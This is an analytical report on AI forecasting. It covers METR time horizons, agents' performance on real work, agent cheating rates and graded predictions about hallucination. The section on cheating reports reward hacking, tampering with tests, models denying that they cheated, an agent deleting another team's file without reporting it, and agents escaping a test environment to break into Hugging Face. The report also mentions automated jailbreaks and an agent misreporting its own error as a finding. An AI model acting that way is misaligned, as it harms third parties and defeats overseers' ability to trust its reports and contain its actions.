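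Progress then sped up. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecasts for software "much too conservative", but noted that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

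*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is roughly 700 to 1,200 times GPT-4's, depending on the estimate used for GPT-4.

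The UK AI Security Institute applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tasks and found slower growth than METR had. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

### How much the horizon can be trusted

The direction and approximate speed of this trend are well established, but the exact length of any one model's horizon is uncertain, especially for the latest models.

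Long tasks are scarce. In March 2026 METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. This scarcity alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and by May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are again estimates, so "about a working week" is better read as a rough length than as 40 hours.

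*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertainty in human times matters. METR's original analysis treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores the people who failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would not change their growth rate, because it would multiply them all by the same amount. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

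Equal proportional increases in time horizon need not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to early 2025 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. The gains since then have been harder to achieve, which a plot of doublings does not show.

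### Why half the time is not dependable

At a 50% horizon, the agent fails as often as it succeeds. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is 80%. The last row of the table comes from METR's May 2026 risk report, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
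| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Best public models, February–March 2026 | about 12 h | about 1.5 h | 8 |

Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled, but the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. The 80% horizon then jumped to about an hour and a half in early 2026, roughly where o3's 50% horizon had been a year earlier. On this evidence, dependability is improving, but the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about a year.

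Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. The two values for Opus 4.5 determine its curve (b is about 0.58), which gives it about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its chance would reach 95% only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. The two-minute figure is an illustration. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because they would require many more short tasks and would depend heavily on technical choices and on any faulty tasks. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes makes the figure even less reliable.

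An agent with a 50% success rate may also fail at the same task every time, so a second attempt often won't fix a failure. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps with the tasks that had mixed results, provided that something can tell a good result from a bad one. For software, an automatic test can often do this. Otherwise a person has to check every result, which uses up some of the time that the agent saved. Errors also add up in jobs with many steps that must all succeed.

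### Trials closer to paid work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and they rarely involve other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

The Remote Labor Index is a collection of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) quotes the index's results for agents of the GPT-5 generation. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. GPT-5 automated 1.7%, despite having a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks. In nearly half of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in over a third, the files were incomplete or malformed. These agents were well out of date by the end of 2026,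 so their scores aren't current.

The article itself describes a newer test, in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It marked the results against the standards it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

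That is less impressive than it sounds, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It could do the coding, but it did not identify its own mistake as the cause of the result.

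In an earlier trial by one of Epoch's researchers, AI had failed every task. By October 2026, Fable 5.1 usually made acceptable basic charts on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. The next models didn't add another clear success. Hong (2026) tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees.

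METR's November update had similar results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models had improved here too, though. The staff rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

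The training method is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results and works best where a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show.

A forecast that agents would be able to complete long tasks alone by 2026 came true if it only required them to succeed about half the time on software tasks with checkable results. Agents were still not dependable across ordinary professional work without anyone checking their results, so the forecast was wrong on a stricter reading.

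### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it includes tampering with the scoring program, looking up the answer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example from Gray Swan's tests. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

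Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios and published the results in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

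The best model cheated in about one run in 125 and the worst in most of its runs. Both were commercial products available in the same year, so whether "AI agents" cheat depends heavily on the agent. GPT-6.2 Astra also had one of the higher hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience among the leading models, so a model can evidently cheat rarely and still guess often.

Cheating rates also vary with the kind of task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reported the same month on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed without cheating 26.1% of the time. Cheating inflated some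 models' scores as much as fivefold.

Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, first briefly and then with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions made four cheat more often. Some of the cheating also changed form, as models searched less for published solutions and probed the test's own computer systems more.

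Cheating directly affects the time horizon. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR corrects for the cheating it finds, but an employer who relies only on an automatic test would count those runs as finished work.

Agents that cheat on a test can also affect systems outside it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Less than five months later, OpenAI's newest models came first in Gray Swan's ranking, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that also mentions the incident.

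## Dated predictions by executives and researchers

Company executives and well-known researchers made some of the most quoted predictions about these weaknesses, mostly in the ten months after ChatGPT's release. None of the people discussed here gave a numerical probability, so nobody can measure their calibration. Several did name a deadline, and most explained their reasoning. In a few cases the reasoning has held up better or worse than the prediction.

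### Sutskever and LeCun on human feedback

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the most hopeful. Shortly before GPT-4 came out, the journalist Craig Smith told him that ChatGPT had credited Smith with awards he had never won. In the transcript HackerNoon published, Sutskever said he was "not that confident" that such limitations would still exist in two years. Later in the interview, he said there was "quite a high chance" that OpenAI's approach would be able to "address hallucinations completely".

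The approach was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a stage of training in which people react to a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they approve of. Sutskever thought that a model learned what it needed about the world in the first stage, when it was trained to predict text, but still had to learn how to answer. He thought that if people objected whenever it made something up, it would learn that this was never acceptable.

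Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that repeated human feedback would not be enough and that the underlying design of language models had to change, according to Turing Post. The magazine IEEE Spectrum contrasted his view with Sutskever's in an article that Upcarta's *ChatGPT's Hallucinations Could Keep It from Succeeding* (2023) dates to 13 March 2023. In a talk that May, covered by Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, he explained that human knowledge is so large that a company could not cover it "by paying a few thousand people in Kenya or India to rate answers". He said it would take millions of vetted volunteers and called the effort "doomed to failure in the long-run". He also argued mathematically that errors build up as a model writes.

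The two years Sutskever mentioned ended in March 2025. If he meant that hallucination would be gone by then, he was wrong, since OpenAI wrote six months later that hallucinations persisted even in the best systems. On a more lenient reading, he made no prediction that could fail, because he said only that he was unsure the limitations would last and put no date on the "quite a high chance". Combining the two remarks and taking "quite a high chance" to mean 80% would give a baseline score of −132, but Sutskever never made that combined forecast.

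LeCun's claim has no date either, so at best it can be called "not yet refuted". That description fits, because models still make things up after a great deal of human feedback. LeCun hasn't changed his mind, and in April 2026 he told an audience that language models were not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

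His practical reason, which assumes that people must rate answers on every subject, has held up less well. Most of the improvement in Google's top model on AA-Omniscience came from declining to answer more often, and in principle a model can learn to recognize that it doesn't know something without anyone checking every fact. OpenAI's diagnosis, that training and testing reward guessing, also implies that the remedy lies in training, where Sutskever looked for it. Sutskever's version was weak because it relied on people to notice falsehoods, and raters often don't know the answer themselves.

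### Gates, Bowman and Altman on the next two years

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, set a firmer deadline in *The Age of AI has Begun*. He expected two flaws in chatbots to be "largely fixed in less than two years and possibly much faster". When asked for travel advice, they might suggest hotels that don't exist, and they got maths problems wrong because they struggled with abstract reasoning. Gates argued that neither flaw was a fundamental limitation of AI and that developers were already working on both. Going by Hetzner's report, *Bill Gates predicts A.I. will change the world more and faster* (2023), the essay appeared on 21 March 2023, so the deadline was 21 March 2025.

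Gates's prediction about maths was accurate, at least if read leniently. Reasoning models became publicly available in September 2024 and got far more maths problems right than GPT-4 had.

The invented hotels are harder to judge. The closest evidence is OpenAI's test on everyday prompts with web search. OpenAI released o3 a month after the deadline, and it did no better than GPT-4o. GPT-5 with reasoning cut the share of responses with a major error to about 5%, which might count as largely fixed on a lenient reading, but it came out in August 2025, five months late. Gates had written "less than two years", so he was wrong about invented facts on both readings, though not by much on the lenient one.

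Gates soon became more careful. In a July 2023 blog post quoted by O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, he was optimistic that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", but he gave no deadline.

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, made a more modest prediction in April 2023. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, he expected several prominent flaws, including hallucination, to improve significantly. He argued that models already had some internal record of which statements were true, that larger models had a better one, and that developers might soon reduce hallucination by making better use of it. His prediction came true on both readings, since false statements were much rarer by December 2026, but he named neither a date nor an amount. His reasoning also looks good, because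 it fits both OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy quite well after the first stage of training and the later gains from models declining to answer.

Sam Altman made his best-known forecast in Delhi, two months after Bowman's. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent South Asian recipes, told him that a made-up ingredient was a serious problem and asked for his view. According to O'Brien, Altman thought OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years. Something like that." By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these". His estimate meant sometime between December 2024 and June 2025.

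The two predictions had different results. The first came true on a lenient reading, because GPT-5 arrived about two months after the period ended and "something like that" covers a delay of that length. On a strict reading, which requires clear progress across leading models by June 2025, it failed because o3 and o4-mini had just done worse than o1 on one of OpenAI's own tests.

The second was wrong under any interpretation. On 4 June 2025, almost exactly two years after the Delhi event, Axios (2025) led its AI newsletter with an item on why AI was still making things up. Three months later, OpenAI published a paper on why language models hallucinate.

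Gates and Altman also gave similar explanations for the errors. Gates wrote that a chatbot invents hotels because it doesn't understand whether the user wants fiction or fact. Altman spoke of a balance between creativity and accuracy, and said the model would have to learn which one the user wanted. Confusion about what the user wants explains few of the errors that researchers measured later. A model gives the wrong birthday for a real person because it lacks the date and its training rewarded guessing, not because it treated the question as a request for fiction. An executive who blames confusion about the user's intent will probably expect a quicker solution than one who thinks the model lacks the knowledge and answers anyway.

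In April 2024, less than a year before Gates's deadline, Fortune (2024) reported that AI experts still considered hallucination "obviously solvable" and expected a solution soon. One of them was Raza Habib, founder of the London start-up Humanloop. His forecast came too late to count here, but it shows how forecasters could keep placing a fix a year or two away as time passed.

### Suleyman's prediction and the bet that never happened

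In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He added that the implications were far more profound than the threat of models getting things a bit wrong. Crovitz recounts the replies in *AI gets accurate*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, said he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet without getting an answer, and invited Yudkowsky to double it. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked Suleyman to elaborate and point to relevant papers.

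Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model still made mistakes 20% of the time. Marcus objected that nobody could accept news, biography or medical information that was made up that often. There is no sign that the two ever agreed on terms. At the end of 2023, Crovitz still called the bet a proposed one. When Marcus reviewed his own forecasts a year later, he mentioned a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage but none with Suleyman.

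The 20% threshold made the forecast measurable only if both sides also agreed on a test. OpenAI's published results show how much the outcome would have depended on which test they chose. In the table, the share is calculated from all responses for the everyday prompts and from all questions for the other two tests.

| Test and model | False answers, or responses with a major error | Below 20%? |
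|---|---|---|
| Everyday prompts with web search, GPT-4o (2024) | 20.6% | No, by 0.6 points |
| Everyday prompts with web search, GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | 4.8% | Yes |
| PersonQA from memory, o1 (2024) | 16% | Yes |
| PersonQA from memory, o3 (April 2025) | 33% | No |
| SimpleQA from memory, gpt-5-thinking-mini (August 2025) | 26% | No |

On everyday prompts, Suleyman would have lost a bet on his forecast if "by 2025" meant before the year began, and won easily if it meant by the end of the year. On PersonQA, he would have won with an older model and lost with a newer one. GPT-4 may have met the threshold before he made the forecast, since HALoGEN found hallucination rates as low as 3% on its easiest task. A bet that specified a percentage but no test would probably have led to a dispute over which test to use.

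Suleyman's prediction was right by his own threshold, applied to the best everyday system at the end of 2025, but wrong on a strict reading. Few people who read "largely eliminated" would have guessed that it allowed one mistake in five, and at the end of 2025 most leading models still gave more false answers than correct ones on AA-Omniscience.

### Predictions with no deadline

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the strongest claim on the other side. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien in an article published on 1 August 2023. She called the problem "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". A language model calculates which strings of words are likely, so in her view it always makes things up, and any correct text is correct "by chance".

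Bender's claim has no deadline. Users of a prediction market later set their own on the page *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, and at one point put the chance of a fix at 8%. If "fixable" means that false statements could disappear completely, Bender's claim has not yet been refuted.

A claim that errors will never reach zero would also be hard to refute with any practical test. If a model answered 3,000 questions without a false statement, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and a sceptic could always write harder questions.

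On the strict reading, Bender claimed that false statements can't become rare enough for the uses that companies proposed, such as answering people's questions. This is still undecided. A major error in about 5% of everyday responses is tolerable for some uses but not others, and judges were still finding invented precedents in late 2026.

Bender's second prediction in the same interview is easier to check. She said that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining failures would probably be in obscure cases where readers were less likely to notice them. That is close to what happened. By 2025 some models scored nearly 100% on simple factual tests but still failed on harder ones.

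The part about chance has fared worse. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon declined many of the questions it couldn't answer and got most of the others right. A system that was right only by chance couldn't pick out the questions it couldn't answer so well. Bender may have meant that the training doesn't aim at truth. That claim is more defensible, but it doesn't show that the errors can't be fixed.

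Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was more cautious about safeguards. In July 2023 he and his colleagues showed that a program could generate jailbreaks automatically by adding strings of characters to a forbidden request. He said at the time that there was no obvious fix. His remark described the present, but read as a forecast that no complete fix would come soon, it has held up, since attackers in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest broke all 24 models. It would not hold up as a forecast that defences couldn't improve, because the best ones did.

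Predictions of improvement have the opposite fault, because they are hard to prove wrong. Altman didn't say what he would measure or how large a reduction he would count as "much, much better". He could have claimed success if the rate of false statements had fallen by a third, or if it had fallen only on easy questions. Crovitz, whose company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites, predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop confabulating", which almost any progress would satisfy.

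Most of what Altman and Bender said is compatible, although O'Brien's article presents them as opponents. False statements could become much rarer but never disappear, and by December 2026 that was roughly what had happened. Only Altman's remark that people would stop talking about hallucination clearly contradicts Bender.

The forecast in the article that best matches the outcome came from Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools. He didn't know if the technology would ever be perfect, but thought it would "probably just continue to get better and better over time". Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, similarly said that models would get some of it wrong at some rate because they predict the next word. Both were right, but neither said when a business could start to trust a chatbot. Gates, Altman and Suleyman tried to do so by giving deadlines.

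### Marcus on GPT-4 and its successors

On 25 December 2022, Marcus published *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, the most detailed forecast from the period before GPT-4's public release. He made seven "dark predictions", but he also guaranteed that "minds will be blown" and expected GPT-4 to eclipse ChatGPT.

The seven predictions were, in short:

1. GPT-4 would be hard to control and make stupid errors that were difficult to foresee.
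2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, and so would its medical advice.
3. "Fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced", and its safeguards would be too weak against jailbreaks or too strict with reasonable requests.
4. Developers couldn't simply connect its output to other programs, such as a database or a virtual assistant, and get predictable results.
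5. It would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks.
6. Getting models to do what people want would remain a critical, unsolved problem.
7. Within a decade, the field would move from purely enlarging language models to combining them with other techniques.

Marcus expected GPT-4 to make the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-3, but fewer of them. Rumours suggested that it was a larger model with much the same design, and he thought GPT-3 had no internal model of how the world works.

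The third prediction was right on both readings. HALoGEN found that an average of 29% of GPT-4's claims were false on tasks where it should answer, so false claims were common, and OpenAI acknowledged at the release that jailbreaks still worked. OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as "not fully reliable" also supports the first reading. The fifth prediction was also right, though it took little foresight.

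The fourth prediction is more debatable. Auto-GPT connected GPT-4 to other software within weeks of the model's release and mostly failed to produce anything useful. But companies also built GPT-4 into products that people paid for. Marcus himself named one, the education company Khan Academy, in an essay he wrote when GPT-4 came out, which Communications of the ACM republished. He was right if he meant that the connection would be unreliable, but probably wrong if he meant that the unreliability would stop people from building useful products.

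In the same essay he wrote that "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure." He called it a failure because it hadn't solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability he had written about in March 2022. He wrote that it was quantitatively but not qualitatively better than GPT-3.5.

Critics had objected to this way of arguing before GPT-4 appeared. They pointed out that newer models soon got right most of the examples Marcus had collected of earlier models' mistakes. Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He made the same defence in his second prediction for GPT-4, writing that the model would solve many of the specific items in earlier tests "but still get tripped up" in longer and more complex cases.

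Fixing a list of known mistakes doesn't show that a model is reliable. But if solved examples never count against Marcus's prediction and each new mistake counts in its favour, the prediction can't fail until models stop making mistakes. He would have taken a greater risk of being wrong if he had said how often GPT-4 would make mistakes.

Marcus has graded his own predictions more openly than most forecasters. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged that the seven predictions had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. He also counted as correct a November 2022 prediction that language models would not immediately make commercial assistants such as Amazon's Alexa much better. But he graded himself without setting criteria in advance, and "largely held true" does not specify which parts failed.

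The same review lists his mistakes. He was "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding. It did, at a valuation of over $150 billion. AI-generated misinformation had spread, as he warned in December 2022, but its effects were smaller than he had feared. This matters for the third prediction, that hallucinations would escalate the risk of misinformation. He called his forecast that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment "overstated". He had also suggested that OpenAI might end up like WeWork, an office-rental company that collapsed, and this had not happened.

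In September 2023 Marcus extended his forecast, saying that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still hallucinate. Just before GPT-5's release in August 2025, he republished the seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. At the end, he told readers that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" in the old essay and trimmed a few lines. He wrote that he had been "right on the money" the first time.

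In the 2022 version, Marcus predicted that GPT-4 would not be trustworthy enough to give reliable medical advice and would occasionally produce dangerous nonsense on medical questions. The 2025 version has no prediction about medicine, and it omits his warning that bad actors would eventually copy much of GPT-4 without its safeguards. He also added agents to the list of things that developers would be unable to build reliably. The medical claim was one of the more testable ones, so removing it made the new list slightly harder to prove wrong.

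GPT-5 still hallucinated, and so did GPT-6 Astra, which guessed on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly. Marcus was therefore right on the lenient reading. He was right on the strict reading only if false statements were common enough to interfere with ordinary use, which is doubtful given the low error rates OpenAI published for both models.

Marcus's explanation has held up less well than his forecasts. If the lack of an internal model of the world were the main obstacle, models of broadly the same design should have kept failing at long tasks. Instead, time horizons grew from a few minutes to about a working week, and mathematical reasoning, which is outside the four weaknesses, improved even more. Marcus could answer that developers achieved this by adding tools, web search and training in reasoning, the sort of combination he called for in his seventh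 prediction. That prediction runs until the end of 2032, and the two sides will probably still disagree about what counts as "purely" enlarging a language model.

### Agents that build software and businesses

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, gave the shortest deadline. In April 2023, probably in the episode of 14 April, he suggested backing hundreds of one-person teams to rebuild a whole stack of business software "using a bunch of agents". He thought "you'll get to that answer in less than a year". All-In Predictions (2025), a website that transcribes and grades the podcast's forecasts, interprets this as a prediction that there would be working replacements for major enterprise software by April 2024.

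He was wrong on both readings, and there is no example of even one person producing one convincing replacement. In late 2023 the best models failed at nearly all software tasks that would take a person an hour, and a large business system takes many people years to build. The closest example All-In Predictions found was Devin, an AI software engineer announced in March 2024, which could do parts of a development job but often failed.

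Palihapitiya offered little reasoning beyond the word "recursively", which suggests that he expected agents to keep improving on their own output. Auto-GPT did work in a loop, but repeating a step doesn't help if the program can't recognize its mistakes. According to All-In Predictions' *E124* (2025), he also predicted in the 14 April episode that agents would take decades to replace good human judgment. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because deciding what a company's software should do takes a good deal of judgment. The second forecast stays open until at least the 2040s.

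Suleyman's forecast about agents was more specific. He proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has three months to create and sell a new product. It would research the market, design the product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price, arrange delivery and collect the revenue. *2023 in AI predictions*, a list compiled at the end of that year, quotes him as saying it was "quite likely" that "over a 5 year period" an AI would be able to do most of those tasks autonomously.

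Suleyman gave different deadlines for this test in 2023, so anyone scoring the prediction has to choose one. The five-year version runs to 2028 and is still open. It is also easier to meet than the test itself, because it doesn't require the business to make a profit, and an AI could meet it by doing most of the tasks, such as the market research, design and paperwork, while a person handled the negotiations.

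The trend in time horizons offers some support. Three months of full-time work is about 13 working weeks. Going from one week to 13 takes 3.7 doublings, or a little over a year at METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. If the pace holds, agents would complete three-month software tasks half the time around the end of 2027, a year before the deadline.

But most of Suleyman's tasks, unlike METR's, have results that a program can't check. An agent can't run an automatic test to find out whether consumers will like a product or whether a manufacturer's offer is fair. Even the leading models of late 2026 fell short on work that calls for such judgment, including Epoch AI's staff tasks. Agents may well be able to do most of Suleyman's tasks by 2028, but it looks less certain that they will be able to run the whole business without supervision.

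### The verdicts side by side

Some speakers have several rows because they made more than one prediction.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will hallucinate often, and jailbreaks will work | GPT-4's release | Right | Right |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 won't connect reliably to other programs | GPT-4's release | Probably wrong | Right |
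| Marcus, December 2022 | The field will move beyond purely enlarging language models | End of 2032 | Open | Open |
| Sutskever, March 2023 | Human feedback may end hallucination | March 2025, if the two remarks belong together | Wrong | Can't be scored |
| LeCun, March 2023 | Human feedback alone won't end hallucination | None | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted |
| Gates, March 2023 | Maths errors "largely fixed" | 21 March 2025 | Doubtful | Right |
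| Gates, March 2023 | Invented facts "largely fixed" | 21 March 2025 | Wrong | Wrong, by five months |
| Bowman, April 2023 | Hallucination will improve significantly | None | Right | Right |
| Palihapitiya, April 2023 | One-person teams with agents will rebuild business software | April 2024 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucination in "a much, much better place" | About June 2025 | Wrong | Right |
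| Altman, June 2023 | People will no longer talk about it | About June 2025 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | Hallucination "largely eliminated" | "By 2025" | Wrong | Right |
| Suleyman, 2023 | An AI can do most of the work of starting a business | 2028 | Open | Open |
| Kolter, July 2023 | No obvious fix for jailbreaks | None | Not yet refuted | Not yet refuted |
| Bender, August 2023 | Hallucination "isn't fixable" | None | Undecided | Not yet refuted |
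| Marcus, September 2023 | GPT-5 and GPT-6 will still hallucinate | Each model's release | Doubtful | Right |

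## Questions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Unlike the executives and researchers, who gave deadlines without probabilities, users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold gave both, mostly on questions about hallucination and agents. They rightly doubted that agents would soon improve or copy themselves. They did worse on hallucination. For most of two years, Metaculus users expected a large improvement that did not come by the deadline.

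### How the two sites produce a probability

On Metaculus, each participant enters a percentage and can change it at any time. The site combines the entries into a *Community Prediction*, which Metaculus describes as a time-weighted median, so newer forecasts count for more. A few extreme forecasts barely move a median. For example, if five people entered 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median would be 10% and the mean would be 27%.

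Manifold is a market that runs mainly on play money called mana (Ṁ). A Yes share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of Ṁ0.30 corresponds to a 30% chance. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying Yes shares, which pushes the price up. The person who wrote the question normally judges the outcome.

A difference of a few points between two Manifold prices means little, because prices sometimes move for reasons unrelated to the question and small bets can move them. In *AI honesty #1*, a market on whether AI would stop producing "random nonsense" by 2027, one trader sold a No position because the site was about to cut the value of mana to a tenth. In *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, a bet of Ṁ10 moved the price from 54% to 53%, on a site that gave new users Ṁ1,000.

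### A fivefold cut in hallucination by June 2025

On 12 June 2023, within days of Altman's forecast in Delhi, Metaculus opened a question on whether OpenAI would release a model that hallucinated five times less than GPT-4 by 30 June 2025. It resolved No. Metaculus lists 65 forecasters, and the crowd scored poorly even though the final Community Prediction was 10%. Its baseline score was −85.7, while a constant 50% forecast would have scored zero. As of November 2023, the median score on Metaculus's yes/no questions was +17.

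The score can be converted back into a probability. If p is the probability the crowd gave to No, then

100 × (1 + average of log₂ p) = −85.7

so the average of log₂ p was −1.857. Two to the power of −1.857 is about 0.28. Over the life of the question, the crowd typically gave No about 28% and leaned about 72% towards Yes. This is a geometric average, which confident mistakes pull down, so the ordinary average of the Yes forecasts may have been somewhat below 72%, but it can't have been higher.

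The forecast history fits this result. In December 2024, with about 200 days left, the crowd forecast on Metaculus was still 80%. If the crowd had stayed at 80% from the start and then switched to 10% overnight, a score of −85.7 would mean it switched about 79% of the way through the question's run, around 20 January 2025. The real decline was presumably more gradual, but most of it must have come in the last few months.

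The crowd was late to lower its forecast. Someone who starts at 80% and thinks the event equally likely to come at any time should lower the forecast as the deadline approaches, even without any news, to 55% halfway through, about 35% with 200 days left and 6% with 30 days left. The crowd's final forecast of 10% was no better than one based only on the time left.

One plausible reason for the delay is that forecasters were waiting for GPT-5 and cared less about the passing months. Some may also have forgotten about the question, since a Metaculus forecast stands until its author changes it. In December 2024 the median and the upper quartile were both exactly 80%, so many forecasts were the same. The number of forecasters then rose from 47 to 65, so more than a quarter of the final group joined in the last months, when the answer was much easier to guess.

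The crowd's *peer score* on the same question was +14.9. This score compares a forecast with those of the other participants, and a crowd's median usually gets a positive one because combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors. The Community Prediction did badly here, but it still gave the correct answer, No, about 1.16 times the probability that a typical participant did, or roughly 28% against 24%.

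GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 (H559, 2023, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*), 38 days after the question's deadline. Its 4.3-fold reduction in hallucination on everyday prompts, measured against a model newer than GPT-4, was close to what the question required. The crowd was nearly right about the size of the reduction but expected it too early. With a deadline two months later, the question might have ended in a dispute or even a Yes, but the models OpenAI had released by the actual deadline, such as o3, were not close to the requirement.

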